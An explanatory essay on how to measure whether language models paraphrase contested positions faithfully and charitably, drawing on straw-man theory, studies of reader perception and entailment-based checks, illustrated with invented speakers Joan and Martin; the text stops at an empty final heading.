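# Measuring whether language models paraphrase contested positions faithfully and charitably

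## What is a faithful paraphrase of a contested position?

A paraphrase restates in new words what somebody else said or believes. A contested position is a view on a political, moral or scientific question that informed people dispute. A small change of wording in a paraphrase of such a position can alter how readers judge both the view and the people who hold it. Journalists and historians have long faced this problem. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and the short answers that now appear above many search results, paraphrase almost any view on request.

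*Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of American adults in an August 2026 Pew Research Center survey said they come across AI summaries in search results at least sometimes. Many of those summaries are probably about things like recipes or opening hours, so the figure doesn't show how often people read summaries of political views. Still, a person who wonders why others oppose a new law can now read a model's account of their reasons without reading anything those opponents wrote.

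### Two statements and ten paraphrases

Joan and Martin are invented, as is everything attributed to them below. Joan wants immigration to stay at its current level for now, and Martin wants more of it. Each has said one sentence, and each sentence has five paraphrases.

| | Joan | Martin |
|---|---|---|
| Original statement | "I would hold immigration at its present level until more homes are built." | "I would raise immigration until the hospitals have filled their vacancies." |
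| Faithful | Joan would keep immigration where it is now until there is more housing. | Martin would admit more immigrants than now until the hospitals have the staff they lack. |
| Loaded in wording | Joan would keep the barrier against newcomers at its present height until there is more housing. | Martin would step up the inflow of foreigners until the hospitals have the staff they lack. |
| Exaggerated in strength | Joan would stop immigration altogether until there is more housing. | Martin would lift every limit on immigration until the hospitals have the staff they lack. |
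| Credited with an unstated reason | Joan would keep immigration where it is now until there is more housing, because she is uneasy about foreign neighbours. | Martin would admit more immigrants than now until the hospitals have the staff they lack, because foreign staff cost less. |
| Improved beyond the original | Joan would keep immigration where it is now until there is more housing, since rents climb fastest where arrivals outpace building, and she would exempt refugees. | Martin would admit more immigrants than now until the hospitals have the staff they lack, since understaffed wards lose patients, and he would pay to train local nurses meanwhile. |

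The faithful versions change the words but keep the policy and its condition the same. A paraphrase is faithful if it attributes to a position's holders what they are committed to, at the strength they gave it, and nothing more. A commitment is something a speaker can fairly be held to because of what they said.

Buchanan and Schiller, writing on the philosophy of language, point out that a person who asserts something is sometimes responsible for more than the literal meaning of the words and sometimes for less. Joan never said "because", but any competent listener would infer from her "until" that housing is her reason, so a summary could fairly report it. Her sentence also has many logical implications that nobody should attribute to her. If she would hold immigration at its present level, it follows logically that she would either hold it there or triple it, yet a summary that reported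 her as willing to "hold immigration steady or triple it" would misrepresent her. Listeners also tend to hold people more firmly to what they stated than to what they hinted, so a paraphraser who turns a hint into a statement makes the speaker more accountable if it proves wrong.

The loaded versions contain nothing false. Joan's "barrier" and her "present level" describe the same limit. Their fault is framing, meaning wording and emphasis that make a position look better or worse without changing its stated content. "Barrier against newcomers" makes the policy sound like something done to people, and "inflow of foreigners" makes Martin's sound like a leak. Anthropic asks its Claude models to use neutral terms in place of politically loaded ones "where possible" (*Measuring political bias in Claude*, 2025). The qualification matters because a paraphraser may have to choose a term when none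 seems neutral to everyone. In the abortion dispute, "fetus" and "unborn child" each strike some people as the ordinary word and others as advocacy.

A paraphrase that exaggerates a position misreports its stance. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) distinguish stances from propositions and arguments. A proposition is a declarative statement, such as "We should increase fuel tax". A stance is the direction and strength of someone's attitude towards a proposition, on a five-point scale from "agree strongly" through "neutral" to "disagree strongly". An argument is a short passage that gives the reasoning behind the stance. The paper uses the term polarization for cases where a reader mistakes a moderate stance for the extreme one on the same side. Mistaking an extreme stance for a moderate one is also an error. For example, a summary in which a committed pacifist "has some doubts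 about the war" understates the pacifist's opposition.

Whether a checker detects an exaggeration depends on the proposition they test. Joan disagrees with "Immigration should rise this year", and someone who held the exaggerated position would also disagree, perhaps more strongly. The proposition "Immigration should fall this year" exposes the difference, because Joan has not called for a fall, while the exaggerated position is that immigration should fall to zero. A checker who only classified people as for or against immigration would miss the exaggeration.

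Saying that Joan is uneasy about foreign neighbours is over-attribution, which means presenting the paraphraser's inference as something the person said. The inference might be right, since people sometimes give a respectable reason in place of their real one. But Joan did not say it, and a reader who has only the summary cannot tell what she said from what was inferred. If a critic then attacked her for the unease, the critic would be attacking a straw man, a distorted version of a position that is easier to attack than the original. Walton and Macagno give a nine-step test for straw men in *Diagnosing Misattribution of Commitments*.

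The improved versions are kinder, but they over-attribute just as much. Joan didn't mention refugees or where rents climb fastest. The strongest version of a position, called its steel man, can be useful in a debate, provided nobody presents it as a report of what someone said. A reader might admire Joan for sparing refugees when it was the paraphraser who added that detail.

Charity is narrower than improvement, because it only means choosing the more reasonable reading where the text or the evidence allows several. Both original statements need it. If we read Joan literally, one new house would count as "more homes", and she would then have no objection to any increase. Martin's temporary rise would last for ever on a literal reading, because somebody is always retiring and the hospitals will never have filled their vacancies. Hardly anyone would read them this way. Joan means enough homes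 to ease a shortage, and Martin means vacancies down to the ordinary turnover. In these cases a reader has to be charitable in order to be faithful, which is why Macagno and Walton (2017), in *Establishing Commitments Between Ambiguity and Misquotation*, treat ambiguity as a problem for any method of working out a speaker's commitments.

### With a source and without one

The paraphrases discussed so far have had a source text, and such a paraphrase may include only what that text supports. In summarisation, *HALoGEN* (2025) counts a statement unfaithful to the supplied text as a hallucination (the usual term for unsupported content in a model's output), even if the statement is factually correct. Suppose Joan did once tell a friend that foreign neighbours make her uneasy. A summary of her one sentence that included this remark would still be unfaithful to that sentence.

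*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) turns the rule into definitions that annotators can apply sentence by sentence. Let D be the source document, s a sentence of the summary, and E knowledge of the world from outside the document. Knowledge of the language, including what people ordinarily use it to imply, belongs with D, not E. ⊨ means "logically implies" and ¬s means "s is false". The last column applies the paper's labels to Joan.

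| Label | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | D ⊨ s, and every event, relation or state in s has an equivalent in D | Joan would keep immigration where it is now until there is more housing. |
| Implicitly supported | D ⊨ s, but some part of s has no such equivalent | If no homes go up next year, Joan would not raise immigration next year. |
| Contradicting | D ⊨ ¬s | Joan would stop immigration altogether until there is more housing. |
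| Fabricated | D implies neither s nor ¬s, and D together with E does not imply s | Joan is uneasy about foreign neighbours. |
| Out-dependent | D alone does not imply s, but D together with E does | Joan's policy would keep some families apart for longer. |
| Ambiguous | Different readings lead to different labels | Joan would let no more immigrants live in the country than live there now. |

The example is ambiguous because "level" could mean the number of people who arrive each year or the number who already live in the country.

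These definitions rule out exaggeration and invented motives, but not framing, since the sentence about the barrier follows from Joan's statement about as well as the neutral one does. They also fit poorly with Buchanan and Schiller's point, because a sentence can follow from what Joan said without being something she is committed to.

Contested positions cause the most trouble with the out-dependent label. Ding and colleagues give a harmless example in which an article describes the golfer Jack Nicklaus wearing a green jacket, the summary states that he won the Masters Tournament, and only a reader who knows what the jacket stands for can confirm it. The sentence about separated families has the same logical form. Given a waiting list for family visas, it may well be true, but it is also what Joan's opponents would say about her. In a political dispute, people often disagree about the outside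 knowledge itself, so supplying it on the speaker's behalf amounts to taking a side. The same researchers object to an older annotation scheme that relied on an idealised "generic hearer", because real annotators differ in cultural background and expertise, and annotators judging Joan's sentence would differ in politics too.

Sometimes a model has no text to paraphrase. If someone asks, "Why do some people want immigration held at its present level?", the model has to describe the position from general knowledge. The strict rule doesn't make sense for this open task, because there is no single text to check the answer against. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes tasks strictly bound to an input, where any ungrounded content is a fault, from open-ended ones, where additions may be acceptable or even necessary as long as they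 introduce no falsehoods. The model has to supply reasons here, since an answer about Joan's side without them would be useless.

In the open task, a paraphrase must instead be judged against what the position's holders believe. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), following earlier work by Augenstein and colleagues, distinguishes judging factuality, which requires an authority outside the exchange, from comparing a response directly with the evidence the model was supposed to use. For a contested position, the relevant facts are about people's beliefs. Whether immigration pushes up rents does not settle whether Joan's allies think it does, so an economist could be right about rents and still be a poor guide to what the allies think.

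Agreement with the training data doesn't make a paraphrase faithful either. *HalluLens* (2025) distinguishes output that is inconsistent with the input from output that is inconsistent with the training data, and treats both as different from factual error. A model might accurately reproduce what its training texts contain about people like Joan, but if their opponents wrote most of those texts, the account would still be wrong about those people.

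This change of standard can reverse a verdict. Suppose surveys found that most people on Joan's side worried about the character of their neighbourhoods as well as about housing. An answer to the open question that left this out would be incomplete, even though attributing the same worry to Joan is over-attribution. People who hold a position also differ among themselves, so "some", "many" and "most" are part of the content, and crediting a whole camp with what a tenth of it believes is also exaggeration. Anthropic's guidance for Claude suggests a practical check, which is to describe each side's views in ways that side "would recognize and support". This is the idea of the ideological Turing test, in which an outsider's account of a view has to pass with its holders as one of their own. The check is good but has an obvious weakness, since people may also recognise themselves in an inaccurate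 but flattering paraphrase, as Joan might in the version with the refugees.

Search summaries often mix the two tasks. For example, a summary might say "Critics say the country lacks the housing" and link to an interview with Joan. That sentence makes a source-bound claim about what Joan said and an open claim about what critics say. It can be right about Joan but wrong about critics in general.

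### Three properties that come apart

Faithfulness is how well a paraphrase matches its source or, in the open task, the beliefs of people who hold the position. Charity is a way of choosing between readings. Even-handedness means treating opposing sides equally well or equally badly, so judging it requires comparing a paraphrase of each side.

Each row of paraphrases about Joan and Martin is roughly even-handed, including the bad rows. For example, saying that Joan would stop immigration and Martin would lift every limit on it misrepresents both equally. When Anthropic tests for even-handedness, it looks for similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence on the two sides, so three detailed paragraphs for one position and a few bullet points for the other earn a low score. Such a comparison can expose favouritism, but not errors that misrepresent both sides to the same degree. A summary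 can also represent both positions faithfully and still clearly favour Martin, for example by giving him an accurate page and Joan one accurate sentence.

A paraphrase can also be charitable without being faithful. Suppose Joan later explains in the interview that by "level" she did mean the number of immigrants living in the country, so nobody new could come until somebody left. A paraphraser who had seen only her first sentence and chosen the milder reading was charitable but got her wrong. After that explanation, only one reading is left, and a faithful paraphrase has to be as harsh as she was. Word-for-word quotation is faithful without being charitable, because it lets the pedant conclude that one new house would satisfy her.

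None of these properties depends on whether the position is correct. This causes difficulty when the two sides make claims of unequal merit. Suppose Joan adds that rents in her city doubled last year, but the city's records show a rise of three per cent, while Martin gives a count of vacancies that the hospitals confirm. (The roles could easily be reversed.) A faithful summary reports both figures as claims. If it leaves readers thinking that the two are equally well supported when the evidence is unequal, it creates false balance. The summariser can correct this by citing the city's records beside Joan's figure, without changing her words. Softening her claim to the true statement that "rents have risen" would misreport her and hide her mistake.

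## When does a paraphrase become a straw man, and how charitable should it be?

Philosophers of argument have long studied misreported positions, mostly because of the straw man fallacy. In *The straw man fallacy*, Walton gives the example of Bob, who holds a moderate environmentalist view on industrial pollution, and Arlene, who replies that people like him want to abolish private property and manufacturing. Following a textbook by Johnson and Blair, Walton sets three conditions for the fallacy: Arlene attributes a position to Bob, Bob holds a different one, and Arlene criticises the attributed position as though it were his.

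These conditions don't specify what counts as Bob's position. Walton, following the philosopher Charles Hamblin, defines it as Bob's commitment set, a list of every proposition he has asserted or conceded in the conversation. The list records only what Bob has publicly committed to, so a checker can compare a paraphrase with it without guessing his state of mind. If Bob is there to answer Arlene, he has special authority over what he thinks now, but he can't change what he was committed to when he spoke.

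Walton counts a misrepresentation as a straw man only if it is used to argue against the person misrepresented. Someone who cites Einstein's physics in support of moral relativism misrepresents Einstein but isn't arguing against him, so there is no straw man. By that standard most bad summaries aren't straw men, because the summariser isn't arguing with anybody. A summary that wrongly says Joan would stop immigration altogether meets Walton's conditions about attribution but not his requirement of criticism. A reader who then argues against that position supplies the criticism, without knowing that Joan doesn't hold it. A measure of paraphrase therefore has to detect misattribution whether or not criticism follows.

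Pragma-dialectics, a theory of argument that Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed, treats a discussion as a way for two people to resolve a difference of opinion. One of its ten rules, the standpoint rule, forbids attacks on a standpoint that the other side never put forward, because such attacks leave the original disagreement unresolved. If Arlene refutes something Bob never held, an audience may wrongly believe she has settled their disagreement.

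### Working out what someone is committed to

Walton and Macagno's nine-step test compares the claim a critic attributes to a speaker with the claim the speaker made. The checker first identifies the attributed claim and whether it serves as the conclusion, a premise, or the link between them in the speaker's argument. The checker then looks for the speaker's own words. If the checker finds none, the critic must find some or the attack fails. If the checker finds some, the next step is to try to derive the attributed claim from them. The attribution stands if the two claims are close enough to equivalent, and otherwise it is a straw man. Anyone with a better reading of the passage can reopen either verdict.

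In one of their easy cases, a citizen proposes a ban on broadcast advertising for beer and wine because it encourages teenagers to drink, and an industry representative replies that you can't get people to give up drinking. The representative treats "people should stop drinking" as the citizen's conclusion, though nothing the citizen said supports that reading. Other cases distort the reasons and leave the conclusion alone, which shows that a summary can report someone's conclusion accurately and still make a straw man of the argument for it. In one, a speaker cites several studies, one of them recent, and a critic scoffs at relying on "just one" study. In another, a critic hears that a motion with majority support failed for lack of a quorum and announces that majority rule no longer applies in Parliament, as though the rule had never had exceptions.

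Most of the difficulty is in judging whether a paraphrase is "close enough". In 1999 Al Gore, then the American vice-president, told an interviewer, "I took the initiative in creating the Internet." People joked for years that he had claimed to have invented it. Walton and Macagno give arguments for and against that paraphrase. Against it, Franklin Roosevelt took the initiative in creating the atomic bomb, and nobody thinks he built it. But if Theodore Roosevelt took the initiative in opening an international court, it is natural to say that he opened it. They decide in Gore's favour because he was listing what he had done in Congress, whose members promote and fund things. They add that even if the sentence was ambiguous, anyone who retold it was obliged to give some reason for their reading. They call this obligation the burden of quotation.

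That verdict rests on a general account that treats interpretation as inference to the best explanation of an utterance. A reading is plausible if it explains the utterance satisfactorily and no rival reading so far does so equally well. The interpreter then asks how much better it is than its rivals and whether it would be wiser to look further before deciding. A paraphraser therefore has to compare readings. Showing that Joan could have meant something isn't enough, because she could have meant many things.

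Commitments also differ in strength, and Walton and Macagno borrow a scale for this from the linguist Jacques Moeschler. The strongest commitments follow from the meaning of the words, so a speaker can't deny them without contradiction. Weaker ones come from using context to fill in what a sentence leaves open, and the speaker can correct these. The weakest are implicatures, which a speaker suggests without stating and can usually disown. A woman who says "Buy me a necklace" has plainly asked for one. If she says only that a necklace is made of gold, she has committed herself weakly, or not at all, to wanting it.

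Joan's sentence has commitments of both kinds. She would hold immigration at its present level "until more homes are built", which firmly rules out a rise today. Her wording also suggests that she would accept a rise afterwards, but she could add "and after that I'd want to look at it again" without contradicting herself. A summary that says she promises more immigration once the homes exist therefore misrepresents a suggestion as a firm commitment.

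In 1961, the British historians Hugh Trevor-Roper and A. J. P. Taylor argued over how closely a paraphrase must match particular passages. Trevor-Roper had harshly reviewed Taylor's book on the origins of the Second World War, and Taylor answered with an eleven-row table comparing what the review attributed to him with his own words. According to one row, Trevor-Roper had him saying that Western statesmen should have conceded all of Hitler's "modest demands", but the passage beside it complains instead that the British struck the wrong balance between firmness and conciliation. Trevor-Roper replied that he had distilled his summary from many passages, so no single quotation could refute it, and Walton and Macagno concede that he had a point. The same caution applies to any automatic check that pairs each sentence of a summary with one sentence of the source, because the most important sentence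 in a fair summary of a long argument may have no single matching sentence.

In *Pragmatics, cognitive heuristics and the straw man fallacy*, Oswald and Lewiński instead test whether the context makes an interpretation plausible. An utterance has a "disagreement space", the range of commitments for which others could fairly hold the speaker accountable. A critic who stays inside it has not built a straw man, even if the reading is unkind. This is more permissive than asking for the best reading, because if two readings of Joan's "level" are both plausible, a critic may choose the harsher one.

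### Faults that a sentence-by-sentence check can miss

*Don't Feed The Trolls* (Aikin and Casey, 2014) distinguishes three ways to give a false impression of a view (distortion, selection and invention) and adds a fault that runs in the opposite direction. For example, suppose Martin gives three reasons for raising immigration: hospital wards are short of staff, the pension system needs younger workers, and the food in the hospital canteen would improve.

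| Type | What happens | Example | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representational straw man | The critic distorts what the holder said | Martin would lift every limit on immigration. | Martin's statement |
| Weak man | The critic picks the holder's weakest real argument and lets it stand for the rest | Martin wants more immigration for the sake of the canteen food. | All of Martin's arguments |
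| Hollow man | The critic invents a silly view and pins it on a vague group | Some people say that hospitals should employ no local staff at all. | Somebody who holds the view |
| Iron man | The interpreter swaps in a more defensible view | Martin would let an independent commission set the number each year. | Martin's statement |

The weak man is difficult to measure because it need not contain anything false. Martin, for example, did mention the canteen. In Aikin and Casey's example, a defender of local food argues that it saves fuel, comes from more ethical farms and supports nearby businesses. A critic shows that the fuel savings are small and calls the whole movement ludicrous. The critic may be right about fuel, and a reader can detect the fault only by comparing the criticism with the arguments it left out.

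Writers usually introduce a hollow man with a phrase like "some say", which is hard to challenge because it's hard to prove that nobody anywhere holds a view. Models regularly write "critics argue" when answering an open question, often with good reason, because the question was about critics in general. But the phrase doesn't identify anyone a checker could ask whether the paraphrase is accurate.

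The Victorian logician Augustus De Morgan, whom Walton quotes, described a subtler version. A critic takes one premise from some members of a party and another from other members, then attributes the conclusion to the whole party. Suppose half of Joan's allies think that a housing shortage is the only good reason to limit immigration, and that there is a shortage. The other half think the country has plenty of homes but want a limit because the schools are crowded. A summary could truthfully report that people on Joan's side consider a housing shortage the only good reason for a limit, and that people on her side think there are plenty of homes. A reader would conclude that her side had refuted itself, even though each member's view is consistent. Answers that a model assembles from many people's writing seem especially prone to this error, since no one person had to make the combined claims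 consistent.

Aikin and Casey don't regard every use of these forms as a fallacy. A music teacher who tells a pupil that the violin sounds like a tortured cat is exaggerating to help. They consider the forms fallacious when someone uses them to end an argument too early and make the other person look unworthy of a hearing. Whether a model commits the fallacy depends partly on what the user asked. A user can reasonably ask for the worst argument for Martin's policy, and the canteen argument is then a fair answer.

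### How much charity?

Charity entered modern philosophy of language through translation. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist translating an unknown language. If the translations have the speakers affirming obvious contradictions, the translations are probably bad. Donald Davidson went further in the 1970s, arguing that we can't work out what people believe unless we take them to be right about most things. If someone seemed wrong about everything to do with hospitals, we would have no reason to think their beliefs were about hospitals.

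These arguments are about a person's beliefs as a whole. Joan and Martin agree about what homes, wards and borders are, which is most of the agreement Davidson needs, but they may still be badly wrong about immigration. An interpreter who took charity to mean reading every disputed sentence as reasonable would in practice judge what is reasonable by their own views, and so would report fewer disagreements than there are.

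Trudy Govier's 1981 article "Uncharitable thoughts about charity" proposed a plainer rule, "interpret as well as you can" (quoted in Younis 2026, *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*). For Govier, that means catching irony, humour, qualifying phrases and the surrounding context. The rule protects a speaker whose qualification a critic has dropped, but it also requires a harsh reading when that reading is correct.

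Charity matters only when careful interpretation leaves more than one possible reading, and theorists disagree about whether it is then required. Oswald and Lewiński treat charity between arguers as a rhetorical choice, although they think that constructive discussions demand more of it than critical ones. Walton requires it of anyone who evaluates the words of an absent speaker. The evaluator should keep strictly to the text and give the speaker the benefit of the doubt. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because an opponent in a debate and an outside evaluator have different jobs. Walton's rule is the better fit for a model that summarises Joan, since the model is in the evaluator's position. Joan isn't there to answer, and the reader hasn't asked for an attack on her.

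A well-known rule lets people who hold a position help judge whether a paraphrase of it is fair. In 2013 the philosopher Daniel Dennett, drawing on his memory of letters from the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, advised critics to begin by restating their target's position so clearly, vividly and fairly that the target would find no fault with the restatement. People now often call this steelmanning, but Younis points out that the rule only requires critics to state the position well, not to strengthen it. The rule is appealing because it needs no theory of meaning. The holder either accepts the restatement or doesn't. In the ideological Turing test, the same people answer a related question.

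The holder of a position is not always a reliable judge of a paraphrase, because Walton's distinction between what people think now and what they committed themselves to earlier also applies here. A politician may object to an accurate report of last year's speech. That objection is good evidence of what the politician thinks now, but poor evidence of whether the report is accurate.

### Does a steel man replace the view it is meant to help?

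There are decent reasons to strengthen an opponent's case. Walton quotes a 1968 textbook by Vernon and Nissen, who argue that an ideology many people have followed for many years must have some merit, and that critics who attack a weak version of it will underestimate their opponents. Aikin and Casey add that truth is more likely to emerge against a strong opponent, that groups with little voice may need help being heard, and that students learn from seeing their thoughts improved. In one of their examples, a student complains that John Rawls's "original position", in which people choose principles of justice without knowing who they are, is impossible, because nobody could know their interests without knowing anything about themselves. The professor turns this into a point about how social relations make us who we are. This is a better objection, but Aikin and Casey admit it would be a stretch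 to say that the student meant it.

A steel man can fail as a paraphrase by replacing someone's argument with a different one. Suppose a woman opposes assisted dying because she believes that life belongs to God. A secular interpreter looking for the strongest version of her view might argue that legalisation would put pressure on frail patients. Many readers would find this more persuasive, but it is not her argument. Strict safeguards might answer it completely without addressing her objection. Interpreters judge strength by their own standards, so their steel men of unfamiliar views are likely to drift towards what they already half believe.

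Defenders of the practice can reply that a labelled improvement misleads nobody. This is mostly right, and a case from Aikin and Casey shows why the label matters. In a 2012 television interview, the Republican politician Eric Cantor denied that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes. The interviewer, Lesley Stahl, knew that he had. A blogger then defended Cantor by arguing that Reagan's tax cuts had outweighed his tax increases, a much more defensible claim, as though that had been the point at issue. This made Stahl look ill-informed, although she was right. The blogger's iron man of Cantor's claim had turned Stahl's objection into a straw man. Had the blogger written "Cantor was wrong, but here is a better claim he could have made", Stahl's correction would have stood.

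The model has to identify the change in its label, for example by stating that the woman argued from religious belief and that a secular opponent might argue differently. If it uses a vaguer label, such as "The strongest case against assisted dying", and writes only about pressure on patients, readers may reasonably suppose that this is what opponents say. People also drop labels when they repeat what they have read.

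### Do readers notice?

Experiments on whether straw men persuade people have had mixed results. In 2009 Bizer, Kozak and Holterman asked participants to choose between two fictitious candidates for public office based on their statements, one of which sometimes contained a straw man. The researchers also varied whether the office was in the participant's own state or a distant one. As Younis recounts, the straw man made no difference across the whole sample. It helped the candidate who used it only when the office was in a distant state, perhaps because people read less carefully when little is at stake. A second experiment tested whether people who like to reach conclusions quickly react differently to straw men, but later accounts of it differ on the direction of the result.

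Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald (2019), in *What makes a straw man acceptable?*, ran three experiments in French. Readers found a straw man more acceptable when it attacked the speaker's argument rather than the conclusion, and when it echoed what the speaker had explicitly said rather than something implied. An exaggeration that keeps most of the original words, such as "financial ruin" for "financial charges", may therefore be harder to spot than a free rewording. Readers became more critical when the straw man introduced the distorted reason with *puisque* (roughly "since"), a word that presents what follows as something the other person has already said.

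The group's 2021 follow-up tested *puisque* and three similar connectives on 162 French speakers, who rated 40 short dialogues on six-point scales. In one dialogue, Barbara says that society should support young parents better because having a child is a large financial responsibility. Alexandre proposes a higher family allowance and gives as the reason either that parents are under economic pressure, which is faithful, or that "it is only about the money". Participants agreed with Alexandre 0.7 to 1.0 points less on average when he distorted Barbara's reasons. This drop is weak evidence that they noticed the distortion, because they might have disliked the remark about money itself. They also rated his distorted replies as 0.76 to 0.95 points less proportionate to what Barbara had said, which is better evidence. *Puisque* lowered agreement by about a quarter of a point, averaged over faithful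 and distorted replies, so it may make readers warier in general. *Comme* ("as") had no effect.

Schumann (2022), in *Do People Perceive the Disagreement in Straw Man Fallacies?*, used the same dialogues to test whether readers see a straw man as a sign of disagreement. In one group, 37 people rated how much Alexandre seemed to agree with Barbara, and in another, 38 rated how much he seemed to disagree. Which question they got made no difference. When both sets of answers were converted to a 1 to 6 scale of agreement, his apparent agreement with Barbara's reason averaged 4.65 after faithful replies and 4.04 after distorted ones. The gap was smaller for her proposal, at 4.65 and 4.42. Schumann concludes from these differences that people are not easily fooled. The differences are real, but the average reader still placed Alexandre on the agreeing side of the scale after a distortion. This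 is understandable in the dialogue about parents, because he supports more help for them in both versions.

Younis ran the most direct test of Rapoport's rule so far, in three preregistered experiments with 200 English speakers each. Participants read six exchanges about which of two charities deserved a donation. Speaker A gave two arguments for one charity. Speaker B restated them accurately, misrepresented them, or didn't restate them, then gave the same argument for the other charity in every version. Each participant saw all three kinds of reply across the six exchanges. In a pilot, 81 other people had rated the accuracy of the restatements from 1 to 7. The misrepresentations averaged 2.54 and the faithful restatements 4.88, so even the faithful ones were rated well below the maximum.

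The table gives the main comparisons on seven-point scales. Cohen's d, in brackets, is the difference divided by a standard deviation, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 medium.

| Outcome | Accurate restatement compared with misrepresentation | No restatement compared with misrepresentation | Accurate restatement compared with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in speaker B | 0.39 higher (0.34) | 0.35 higher (0.30) | No significant difference |
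| Reasonableness of B's reply | 0.74 higher (0.55) | 0.67 higher (0.49) | No significant difference |
| Agreement with B and persuasiveness | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Choice of charity | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Misrepresentation made B seem somewhat less trustworthy and reduced B's ratings for reasonableness rather more, but it didn't make B less persuasive, although Younis had predicted it would. Younis suggests that participants judged the charities on B's own argument, which never changed, and judged B's conduct separately. A distortion that readers recognise as unfair may therefore leave them with the same opinions as an honest reply would.

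The prediction that accurate restatement would earn more trust than silence also failed. The estimated gain was 0.04 points with a standard error of 0.11, so a real gain of about a quarter of a point remains possible. Younis offers two explanations. The first is that Speaker B restated A's arguments without answering them, whereas earlier research on persuasion found that speakers gain credibility when they both acknowledge and rebut opposing arguments. The second is that the participants were bystanders whose own views were not restated, while the benefit Rapoport and Dennett had in mind was mainly for the person whose view the critic restates.

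These results offer little reassurance about summaries. In the experiments by Younis and by Schumann's group, participants read the original statement just before the distorted one, but someone who asks a model what Joan thinks usually sees only the answer. Oswald and Lewiński say listeners protect themselves by checking whether a speaker seems trustworthy and whether the message is consistent with itself and with what they know. A fluent summary of an unfamiliar view can pass both checks and still be wrong. The charity exchanges also deliberately avoided politics. According to *Fallacies and biases* (2024), a study of the straw man, people tend to accept political arguments that suit their ideology and reject those that don't. Readers may therefore be least alert to distortions about people they already oppose.

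### What a measure has to record

A reader's confidence in a summary is poor evidence of its faithfulness, so judges need the source in front of them. For each claim that a summary attributes to someone, they need all the passages that bear on it, because the claim may fairly distill several. They also need to grade how firmly those passages commit the speaker, because a yes-or-no label would treat overstatement and contradiction as equal errors. For example, the claim that Joan will accept more immigration once the homes exist overstates something she suggested, while the claim that she would stop immigration altogether contradicts something she said.

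It would help if judges wrote down the plausible readings of an ambiguous statement before seeing the paraphrase, since the paraphrase may make one reading seem more natural. A paraphrase that matches any of those readings can then count as faithful, and a separate score can measure whether it chose a more reasonable one. If a single score covered both, a model could raise it by softening statements that were harsh but clear.

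Checking claims one at a time will not catch a weak man, so a measure also has to compare the summary's arguments with the holder's full list and consider how much weight the holder gave to each. In the open task, that list has to come from people who hold the position, and which claims they accept together matters as much as which claims they accept individually. A survey in which half of Joan's allies accept one claim and half accept another does not show that anyone accepts both.

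A paraphrase can also err by making a position either weaker or stronger than the original. A model that weakens half the positions it describes and strengthens the other half could look accurate on average, so the two kinds of change need separate counts, with any unlabelled improvement counted as an error. A rating scale from "unfair" to "generous" would wrongly give an iron man the top score.

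## Do models credit people with things they did not say?

In the usual automatic check on a summary, a language model splits the summary into short claims, and a second model decides whether the source entails each one. This second step is called natural language inference. The source entails a claim if the claim is definitely true given the source, contradicts it if the claim is definitely false, and is neutral otherwise. The summary's score is the share of its claims that the source entails.

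Joan's statement was "I would hold immigration at its present level until more homes are built." Suppose a summary reads, "Joan says the country is short of homes. She would keep immigration where it is now until there are more." The second sentence is faithful. The first presents something she implied as something she said, but it can still pass the check. The splitter may reduce it to "Joan thinks the country is short of homes", and the checker then tests whether she thinks so, not whether she said so. If the splitter keeps "says", a strict checker will label the claim neutral, the same label it would give the invented claim that Joan is uneasy about foreign neighbours. None of the checker's three labels is for a claim whose content is fair but whose verb is wrong.

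Splitting can also lose conditions. Joan's policy might be split into "Joan would keep immigration at its present level" and "Joan thinks more homes are needed". Both claims look supported, but the "until" that joined them is missing, so a summary that made her temporary limit permanent could still get a perfect score. A splitter has to keep each condition attached to the claim it limits.

### Separating the stated from the implied

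*Entailed Between the Lines* (Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues, 2025) divides entailment into two labels. An explicit entailment follows from the words and grammar of the text, for instance through synonyms. An implied entailment takes a further step, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the world or a sense of what people usually mean. In one example, a cashier asks Alex whether he has brought a bag, and Alex curses himself for forgetting and says he needs to buy one.

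| Label | Claim about the scene |
|---|---|
| Stated (explicit entailment) | Alex needs to purchase a bag for his groceries. |
| Implied (implied entailment) | The grocery store does not provide free bags. |
| Contradicted (contradiction) | Alex remembered to bring a bag. |
| Neither (neutral) | The cashier is middle-aged. |

Their dataset has 10,000 short premises and 40,000 claims, spread over the four labels. Google's Gemini-Pro wrote most of it, starting from existing collections of indirect answers ("I am too tired", in reply to a party invitation) and of social norms. The six researchers labelled a sample of 200 pairs, three people to a pair, and the majority label matched the dataset's 93.5% of the time.

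In four widely used older training datasets, only 4% to 16% of the entailed claims were implied rather than explicit. Models trained on those datasets recognised at least 90% of the explicit entailments in the new dataset but only 50% to 71% of the implied ones. A checker trained on the older data will therefore often reject a fair implication as unsupported. A better-trained checker accepts the implication, but if it uses the old three labels, its output doesn't show that the speaker never said it.

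Large models did only moderately well with the four labels after seeing eight examples. GPT-4o got 75% right overall and 61% of the implied entailments. Claude 3 Sonnet was the exception in doing better on the implied entailments, with 74%, than overall, with 69%. These models date from 2024, so their scores are probably a poor guide to how current ones would do. A more informative result is that T5-XXL, a much smaller model, reached 92% overall and 88.5% on implied entailments after training on the dataset. When it only had to tell implied entailments from explicit ones, it was right 97% of the time. So a checker can learn the distinction, at least for everyday scenes. Accuracy fell to 70% when a model trained on the conversations was tested on the social situations, and a political essay differs more from both than they do from each other.

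The "implied" label is also too broad for reports of what someone believes. In another example, Jeanette has tried many times to settle a noise problem with her neighbour and "reluctantly" complains to the homeowners' association. The dataset counts it as implied that she thinks bad neighbours should be held accountable for disruptive behaviour. She may think so, but she might only want to sleep. Havaldar and colleagues acknowledge that an implication may hold for some readers and not others, and that their label combines logical consequences with conversational hints. Speakers can usually disown the hints but not the logical consequences, so a check on attribution would need to separate the two.

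### Hostile readings of harmless remarks

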